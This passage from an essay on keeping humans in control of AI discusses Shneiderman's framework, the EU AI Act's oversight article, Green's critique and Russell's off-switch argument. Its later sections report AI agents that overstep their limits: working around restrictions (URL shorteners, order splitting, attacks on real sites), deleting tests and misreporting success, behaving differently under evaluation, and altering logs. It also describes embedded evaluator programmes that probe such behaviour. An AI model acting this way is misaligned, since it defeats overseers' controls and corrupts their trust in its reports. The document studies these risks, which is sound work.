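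In the second reply, three academics in the United States, Australia and Britain wanted to replace "humans first" with "human values first". They wrote ten commitments for designers, six for stakeholders and ten for regulators. Designers would promise users "ultimate control", and regulators would promise to recognise the need for human oversight and provide mechanisms to meet it. They didn't explain how to tell whether a mechanism worked.

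The first reply recommended public reporting for AI, similar to the detailed annual reports that the US Congress required when it first authorised electronic surveillance in criminal investigations. Those reports covered how well the techniques worked and were still useful fifty years later. The reply also recommended formal assessments before an organisation uses an algorithm in hiring, education or public services.

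### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Providers can build the measures into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") to carry out.

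The article lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These abilities correspond to only two of the senses of control distinguished earlier.

| What the system must enable the overseer to do | Sense of control |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Understanding |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Understanding |
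| Interpret its output correctly | Understanding |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Veto |
| Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | Veto |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes supervisory control, except that the human overseers don't set the goal. The provider and the deployer's managers decide what the system is for.

The text requires the overseer to understand the system and have a means of stopping it, not just be present. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

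The weakness of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that it requires people to be "enabled" to understand and override a system, which does not ensure that they will. The clearest example is the clause on over-reliance, which only requires that people can remain aware of the tendency. Someone who knows about automation bias can still approve a wrong recommendation. The article refers to effective oversight but does not state what proportion of errors an overseer has to catch.

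One provision goes further by requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm any remote identification from a face or another bodily feature before the deployer acts on it. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and they err independently, both will confirm only 9%. But both are reviewing a match proposed by the same system, and if the same false matches mislead them both, the figure will stay close to 30%.

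The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it need not apply if it is disproportionate under European or national law. A false match in these settings can do some of the worst harm.

These requirements are not yet binding on high-risk systems. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment to the EU AI Act called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

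### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Before the Act passed, Green (2021) criticized such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. He defined human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge considers a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. He found three approaches to oversight in the documents.

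| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law | A token reviewer is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

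The restriction on solely automated decisions comes closest to requiring only that a person be present. It can encourage an agency to hire someone to click "approve", because the click exempts the decision from the restriction. Officials in Europe and Britain noticed this and said that rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement.

Green's evidence on discretion is more troubling because it concerns people who actually use it. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. When these judges used their discretion, the results got worse by the standards the policy was supposed to serve.

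In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training doesn't eliminate this kind of over-reliance, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. These experiments are directly relevant to Shneiderman's recommendation of explanations as a means of control.

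How often a reviewer agrees with an algorithm is a poor test of whether oversight is meaningful, although some official guidance understandably treats frequent agreement as a sign that it is not. Douer and Meyer's model implies that a sensible person rarely overrules a machine that is better at the job. A reviewer given a quota of disagreements could meet it by overruling cases at random.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules protect the wrong people. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green saw a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. His argument is a little too simple,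 since a score could influence some sentences without determining any. But he was right that the judge's discretion did nothing to make the score more accurate.

The human reviewer can also take the blame for a system's error. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked more carefully, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them that system.

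Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green thinks the agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that people constantly need to overrule.

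That last step is too hasty, because an algorithm may be accurate in general but badly wrong in a few cases that a person can recognise, such as when somebody has entered the wrong date of birth. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening tool's errors. He also accepts that some designs help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. His evidence is therefore a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but a weaker reason to reject oversight that an agency has tested.

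Green's remedy is close to Shneiderman's layers, which also place much of the responsibility with organisations and outsiders. The main difference is that Green first asks whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, while most of Shneiderman's recommendations are about how to build and run one well.

### British proposals in late 2026

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted the core of this criticism in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which followed an inquiry with ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. In its passage on automated decisions, quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the report states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have enough knowledge and independence to form a view that is not simply shaped by the machine's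 output.

Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, added that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. A benefits officer who has two minutes for each case, and whose manager queries every disagreement, has very little control even with an override button. Crick also pointed out that people other than the operator matter. The person who loses the benefit may not know that AI was involved, and needs reasons and somewhere to appeal. As with the pain pump, a single axis for human control does not show the difference between the two people.

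The committee also wanted safeguards beyond reviewers. It complained that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot risks, and it wanted responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the committee made 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI law, a regulator that could take systems off the market, and advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Advance approval resembles Green's proposal, except that a regulator would decide instead of the public.

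The committee also recommended banning the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control. It treated control as a condition of building these systems, a far stricter demand than Article 14's stop button.

The government had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

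On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should get what they want from AI and be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI does good.

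The compact's first guardrail goes well beyond the G20's 2019 term "human-centric", which could describe a fair system that nobody can stop. The guardrail covers the system's goal, people's understanding of the system and their power to veto it. Taken literally, its word "always" would rule out airbags, which nobody can stop once they fire. The principle makes sense only if control can belong to the people who design, test and license a system, and in that case the compact would have to specify whose control counts.

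The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards only require a company to name a responsible person and install a way to stop the system, they will repeat the mistake Green found in the earlier policies. To make human control a requirement, they would also have to call for evidence that the person notices real faults and can stop the system in time.

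## The objection that the framework ignores systems with goals of their own

The British committee that wanted to ban AI systems able to evade human control was worried about a case that Shneiderman's chart leaves out, in which a product has good controls but evades them. On the chart, people have little control over a product only when its designer gave them too few controls, or controls they can't use in time.

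Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Shneiderman treats a high level of human control as something designers can choose to build into a product.
2. They can do so only if the product responds to its controls as they intended.
3. A system trained to pursue an objective over many steps may not respond that way.
4. For such a system, developers therefore have to achieve human control before they can offer it, and adding controls to the interface is not enough.

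In 2022 Shneiderman told the technology site TechTalks that designers could combine high automation with high human control "through careful design". He also predicted in his book that a human-centered approach "will reduce the out-of-control technologies".

Every machine needs controls that work as intended, and ordinary faults such as failed brakes or stuck buttons can prevent that. These faults do not cause a machine to work around its controls, but a system that pursues an objective over many steps may try a second route when something blocks the first, even if the obstacle is a control that somebody put there on purpose.

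Few critics seem to have put this objection to Shneiderman directly. At his 2024 lecture, an audience member said that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and asked when to expect the change that would destroy humanity. Shneiderman disagreed and said he would rather spend his time designing AI with positive outcomes. The audience member was asking about how much harm AI might do and did not raise whether its controls would work.

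Shah's reply about the hammer did not raise this objection, since he agreed with Shneiderman that AI has no agency. Ryen White, who studies search systems, came closer to the objection after the 2026 keynote. In comments that Shneiderman forwarded to his mailing list, White described how to keep people in control as a "key question" and found it especially interesting now that AI can take on long, complex tasks. But White was suggesting a research topic and did not claim that the framework had failed.

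### Russell on machines with fixed objectives

The general argument comes from research on AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one of its best-known statements in *Human Compatible* (2019). In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. But people leave things out of the objective. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not exclude his food, so it turned to gold too.

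Russell argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. Staying on would help it achieve almost any objective. For example, a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if somebody switches it off.

His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence of it. He illustrates this with a robot that could book its owner, Harriet, an expensive hotel room. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

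| Option | Expected value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| Book the room at once | +10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the room and let her switch it off if she objects | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18 |

There is a 60% chance that Harriet would like the room, and in those cases it is worth 30 to her on average. In the other 40% she stops the robot and loses nothing. The robot does best by leaving the decision to her, because she knows whether she would like the room and the robot doesn't.

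The advantage of asking disappears as the robot becomes more certain. If it estimated that the room was worth between +5 and +15, the average would still be +10, but Harriet would never object, so the robot would gain nothing by asking her. If asking took time, or if Harriet sometimes made mistakes, the robot would do better by going ahead. Horvitz's LookOut compared the value of asking and acting in much the same way to decide whether to open a calendar, whereas Russell applies the reasoning to whether a machine lets people turn it off.

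Russell's argument supports the objection but narrows its conclusion. He thinks people can design control into a machine, provided they change its goals and not only its controls. Developers train today's AI agents, partly on people's judgements of the agents' work, rather than programming them with explicit probabilities of this kind. They then have to find out whether the agents defer to people when they should.

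### A thermostat, a route planner and a purchasing agent

A thermostat has a goal in an obvious sense, because it acts to hold a room at a set temperature. Its sensor can fail and leave the room too hot. But if the owner turns the heating off on a freezing night, the thermostat does nothing to turn it back on, because it follows one fixed rule. The objection therefore doesn't apply to thermostats, and Shneiderman is right to count them as a success.

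A route planner is more capable, because it compares a huge number of possible routes. Suppose a driver ticks "avoid tolls" and the program removes the toll roads from its map before searching. Every route it finds will then avoid tolls. The program searches only through roads, so its options never include unticking the box.

A route planner can pursue the wrong objective, for instance by sending drivers past a primary school to save each of them a minute. But the driver can see the route on the screen and turn somewhere else, so in this case careful design does keep the driver in control.

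Suppose a manager gives an AI agent a company card and asks it to buy ten office chairs, with a limit of $500 per order. The agent chooses chairs that cost $90 each, or $900 in total, and places two orders of $450.

This product's controls place it in the top right of Shneiderman's chart, where human control and automation are both high. The manager set the goal and the limit, can see each purchase, and can press a button to cancel. But the manager had no chance to approve a $900 purchase, and the limit's whole purpose may have been to provide that chance.

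If the limit existed only because the card company rejects payments above $500, the agent would have been right to split the order, as a sensible human assistant would. The agent therefore has to respond to the reason for the limit as well as to the number, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. The manager can't use an on-screen control to ensure that the agent responds to that reason.

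| System | What it searches through | Whether it can get round a user's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nothing, because it follows a fixed rule | No |
| Route planner | Routes on a map | No, if the map leaves out the forbidden roads |
| Purchasing agent | Any action its tools allow | Yes, if another permitted action has the same result |

Shneiderman has a good reply, which is an interlock. The bank could cap the card at $500 a month, and the agent couldn't exceed that by splitting the order. Such a cap works whether or not the agent cooperates, because the agent can't change it.

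But an interlock blocks only the routes its designer anticipated. The agent might rent the chairs, or charge them to an account the company already has with a supplier. The designer could block those routes too, but eventually the agent could buy very little. The more actions an agent can take, the more the designer relies on it to respect the purpose of a limit, and the stronger the objection becomes. To place such a product on the vertical axis, someone would have to test whether its limits hold, not just list its controls.

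### Whether the objection needs real intentions

Shneiderman has not replied directly to this objection, but several of his remarks could serve as replies. In his 2026 letter to Shah, he wrote that "only people have intentions", and he counted goals and desires among the things people have and computers lack. If he is right, no system has goals of its own, and the objection might seem to be about something that doesn't exist.

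That reply holds only if a system with no intentions will do as people ask. In *UX Roundup*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2026) explicitly argues that it will. He expects AI far more intelligent than people by about 2030, but still thinks people will remain in charge. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to dominate and reproduce, but people designed AI, so it has no desires and "will do what it is told".

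The conclusion doesn't follow. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will still capture a queen that its opponent leaves undefended. Russell's coffee robot has no evolved drives either, and it would try to stay on only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report that is a fair test of the point. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. Claude had:

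- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used URL-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The case of the fetch tool is much like that of the card with the spending limit, because engineers had limited one action and Claude got the same result with another.

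Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. But it briefed the White House because some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (2026, in Ukrainian), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, also mentions OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information.

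An organisation that charges for its data lost the fee whether or not Claude intended anything. The objection therefore rests only on Claude's behaviour, and the restriction failed even if Shneiderman is completely right about intentions.

The objection also doesn't depend on systems having goals of their own. The purchasing agent was pursuing the manager's goal and overstepped only in the means it used. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its September assessment of some more serious incidents earlier in 2026, when models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. It called the actions misaligned but found that the models were only trying to solve the exercises, and sometimes tried to stop. They did not hide what they had done.

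Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for the stronger case, in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In the company's earlier research, models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in scenarios its researchers had written. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The evidence for such motives is therefore weaker than the evidence for overstepping, and the objection does not depend on it.

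Intentions do matter for deciding who is to blame, and Shneiderman emphasizes them mainly for that purpose. If an agent splits an order to get around a limit, the manager or the developer must answer for it because the agent can't, but blaming them does not make the limit work.

### How often agents overstep

Most of Anthropic's cases came from evaluations, which may misrepresent ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks at OpenAI. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use.

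The gap seems to depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, with true and false descriptions having opposite effects. The tests may therefore exaggerate how badly agents behave in ordinary work. They also show that whether an agent follows a restriction can depend on how it interprets the situation, which is worrying in a system that a person is supposed to control.

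*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more direct estimate, based on records of 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Around 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it.

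In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It failed to convert one and deleted it, then told the user, with a tick mark, that it had converted the tests.

A rate of 2% is low for one session but not for a working month. If each session carries an independent 2% chance of a severe case, the chance of at least one in 50 sessions is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Real sessions are probably not independent, because some tasks and some agents cause more trouble than others. The sample came from a public dataset and from the coding work of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The figures still support a moderate version of the objection, which is that agents usually respect their limits but a designer can't assume they always will.

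### Malicious actors, biased data and flawed software

When the questioner at the 2024 lecture compared AI to nuclear weapons, Shneiderman answered that he saw three real threats: malicious actors, biased training data and flawed software. *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, his 2023 history of his mailing list, had listed the same three as obstacles that reliable, safe and trustworthy systems must overcome.

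An agent that works around its limits could count as flawed software, and the security incidents of 2026 fit that description well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. All the incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

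The configuration error explains how the models reached real targets, but only part of what they did there. Anthropic later edited a transcript from one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It reported that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so clearer information was not enough to correct the model's behaviour.

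The list of threats can cover these cases, but only if "flawed software" is broadened to include faults that the usual remedies don't fix. If a program that checks a spending limit has a bug, an engineer can find the faulty line and change it. But no engineer wrote a line telling Claude to use a URL shortener. That behaviour came from training, so developers have to change it with more training and then test whether the change holds in situations the training didn't cover.

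In the 2023 history, Shneiderman wrote that he now thought it more realistic to seek safer systems than to promise fully safe ones. This helps his case because it lets him accept imperfect controls. But a control that works 98% of the time and one that always works would look the same on his chart.

### Leaving the details to AI

At the 2024 lecture, Shneiderman objected to letting AI handle the details and added that the human can always override the AI's choices.

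Staying in charge of the details is good advice for the manager buying chairs. Someone who places each order personally will not be surprised by two orders of $450. Splitting the order and using a URL shortener were both details, so Shneiderman is right about where agents overstep.

His claim about overriding is harder to accept, because it assumes the point in dispute. People can override only the choices they notice, and both orders may have shipped before the manager looks at the screen. Even a clearly visible warning may not help much. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused a dangerous command when the software asked them to approve it.

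Following the advice would also remove most of the benefit of an agent, because people would have to handle all the details themselves. Shneiderman's proposal to build only tools would work only if developers and customers accepted that loss.

### Whether machines can exceed human intelligence

In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman urged readers to "reject the idea" that autonomous machines could surpass or replace people in "any meaningful notion" of intelligence, creativity and responsibility. If he were right, people could expect to outthink a system that tried to evade its controls.

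He argued that machine learning repeats the past. He pointed to Google Flu Trends, a project begun in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from people's Google searches. It worked until people changed how they searched and Google changed its algorithms. The predictions then went wrong, and Google shut the site down. He also thought that algorithms fail in new situations because they lack common sense.

Mathematics has since produced strong evidence against the part about intelligence. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A system that only repeated the past could not have found a new proof. As OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof also settles other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians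 had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

Shneiderman could reply that people posed the conjecture and decided that it mattered, and that a meaningful notion of intelligence includes knowing which questions to ask. It is reasonable to value that ability. But in the same essay he also doubted that algorithms alone could match or exceed people on well-defined tasks, and proving a conjecture is a very well-defined task. The evidence on creativity is less clear, though a new proof of a famous problem would count as creative if a person had found it.

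Only the part about responsibility is unaffected, because a model can't be held responsible for a mistake in its proof any more than a calculator can. Mica Endsley was more careful about the future in a debate with Shneiderman over whether AI could be a teammate. Shneiderman quotes her as agreeing that it could not "with today's technology" and then asking what would be possible or desirable later.

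The objection doesn't depend on machines being more intelligent than people, since splitting an order takes very little intelligence. Greater intelligence makes the work harder for people to check, but the conjecture is a hopeful exception. The day after the models found the proof, it was available in Lean, a language in which a simple program can check every step, so people can trust the result even if they can't follow the reasoning. No similar program can check whether a purchasing agent respected the purpose of a limit.

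### Activity logs and incident reports

Much of Shneiderman's programme withstands the objection because it doesn't depend on the system obeying its controls. For example, an activity log records an agent's purchases whether or not the agent was allowed to make them. The log is more important if the agent can't be relied on to stay within its limits.

Logs served this purpose in the 2026 cases. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found the models that had reached the open internet. In the session with the deleted test, the agent mentioned the deletion in its recorded reasoning but left it out of its final summary, which was misleading.

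Shneiderman compares such a log to an aircraft's flight recorder, which has to survive a crash but doesn't need protection from tampering by the aircraft itself. An agent might alter its log, since the case studies that Anthropic has published include one agent altering records and another mislabelling a transcript. The log therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, for the same reason that the spending cap belongs at the bank.

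Somebody also has to read the log in time. According to Sizov, Anthropic discovered the actions it reported in October through a review of its models' activity that began in July. In one case, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A log can't stop an agent from doing this, but reading it sooner would let the company warn the police sooner.

Shneiderman proposed modelling incident reports on schemes such as the Federal Aviation Administration's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and wanted companies to report all failures and near misses. Anthropic's October report is a partial example. It describes cases with little real-world impact, which a company could most easily have kept quiet. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and left out the names of the organisations and some of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can't tell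 from the report how many similar cases the company missed.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Independent oversight is the part of Shneiderman's programme most relevant to the objection, because an outsider can test whether a system obeys its controls. In late 2026, AI companies began giving such outsiders desks in their offices.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside the company is not enough. Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and some of the most serious failures could happen during that time. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which testers can't learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently if it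 recognises that it is being tested.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had already tried a closer kind of review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

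Anthropic went further in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did, and that they should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

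METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that this had happened, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it implies.

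A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessments test almost exactly what the objection claims about trained systems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

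The access is narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations and OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

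Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

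Evaluators inside AI companies work on better terms than an outside tester who has only the finished model, but on weaker terms than a public investigator. The NTSB did not need Tesla's permission to publish its account of the Williston crash. The evaluators work under an agreement with the company whose controls they are testing, and the company can decide not to renew it.

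## Whether developers can choose tools over agents

Shneiderman's obvious answer to the objection that AI agents can work around their controls is that developers could build supertools instead. That answer works only if tools can do most of what people want from agents, and if developers who choose tools can survive competition from those who don't.

### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

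Researchers debated this question long before AI agents were on sale. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought it had overlooked a safer design he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

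Karnofsky's proposal, which Gwern Branwen quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes software as working in two steps. An agent calculates which action would best achieve an aim, then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but then shows the user the recommended action, its likely effects and the alternatives. As long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the one that acts. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because it has no instructions to bring anything about.

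Karnofsky's tool AI is a stricter idea than Shneiderman's supertool. A thermostat switches the heating on automatically, which Shneiderman accepts because its owner set the temperature. Karnofsky's tool would only recommend turning the heating on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that showing people a plan is much harder than it sounds. The only full justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through an enormous number of positions, so a useful tool has to select what to tell its user. Programmers then have to define what makes an explanation good. If they define it by how pleased the user is with the outcome, the program may do best by telling the user something false. Yudkowsky also imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Nobody could check by hand whether the protein would fold as predicted,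 so users would have to trust the answer.

He also denied that software's natural role is to give advice. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without human input, because getting that input would take more effort than it was worth.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to assume that a tool is safe, but a weaker reason to think it is no safer than an agent. By default, a tool leaves a pause between its output and any action, so scientists who can't check the protein by reasoning can still test it in a dish before they give it to a patient.

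### Whether acting is worth more than advising

Branwen argues that tools will lose out to agents anyway. His first premise is that customers want results more than advice. For example, people would rather get to their destination without driving than receive excellent directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than the tip.

Driverless taxis are good evidence that people often want a task done for them, even when they have good tools for doing it themselves. Drivers have had good directions on their phones for years, but many people still pay Waymo to do the driving. Programmers seem to feel the same way about some of their work, since experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking more often than beginners do.

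But some people pay for products that leave the decisions to them. Bloomberg Terminal users, for example, together spend about $6 billion a year on theirs. Traders often know things about their clients and their own tolerance for risk that aren't in the terminal, and some presumably enjoy the work. Agents have the clearest advantage when the customer cares about the result and has nothing to contribute to the process.

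Branwen's second premise is that the person becomes the slow step. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by at most:

1 / h

Branwen's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software becomes.

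The person may also become the main source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, in Branwen's account, human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Developers of coding agents have behaved much as this premise predicts. For example, Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automatic check.

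Amdahl's law also limits how much anyone gains by removing the person. A drug trial can take years, and the doctors who choose which drug to test might take a week, so replacing them with an agent would hardly bring the result forward. The pressure to remove people is therefore strong in trading and software, where the machine's part takes seconds or minutes, and much weaker where the rest of the process is slow.

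### One software fault, handled three ways

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice. When the payment company takes more than 10 seconds to reply, the shop's software assumes that the payment failed and sends it again. There are at least three possible repairs:

- wait 60 seconds before trying again
- look for duplicate charges every night and refund them
- number each order, so that the payment company ignores a repeat

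Only the third removes the fault. The first is the easiest, because it changes a single number.

A supertool would trace the payment through the program, highlight the line that sends it again, and preview all three repairs. The programmer would choose one, adapt it, test it and release it. A supervised agent would find the cause, choose a repair, write it and test it, then show the programmer the changed lines and wait for approval. An unsupervised agent would release the repair as soon as it passed the tests.

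These invented but plausible figures show how long each might take, in minutes:

| Step | Supertool | Supervised agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Choosing and writing the repair | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewing before release | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Programmer's share of the total | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Review takes longer with the supervised agent because the programmer is unfamiliar with the code. At these speeds, dropping the review makes the repair three times as fast. If the agent became ten times faster, the repair would take 21 minutes with review and one minute without it, so dropping the review would make it 21 times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the agent gets faster, even if the review remains just as useful.

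Suppose the agent chooses the 60-second wait. The repair passes because the shop's test simulates only a 15-second delay. The supervising programmer sees one changed number and passing tests. To object, the programmer would have to think of the other two repairs unprompted, which may be difficult. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who oversaw coding agents became "cognitively distant" from the code and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. With the unsupervised agent, the shop learns of the mistake when a payment takes two minutes and a customer complains.

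Switching from the supertool to the supervised agent accounts for 50 of the 70 minutes saved, but the programmer no longer chooses the repair. Switching from the supervised agent to the unsupervised one saves the other 20 minutes, and the programmer loses the veto as well.

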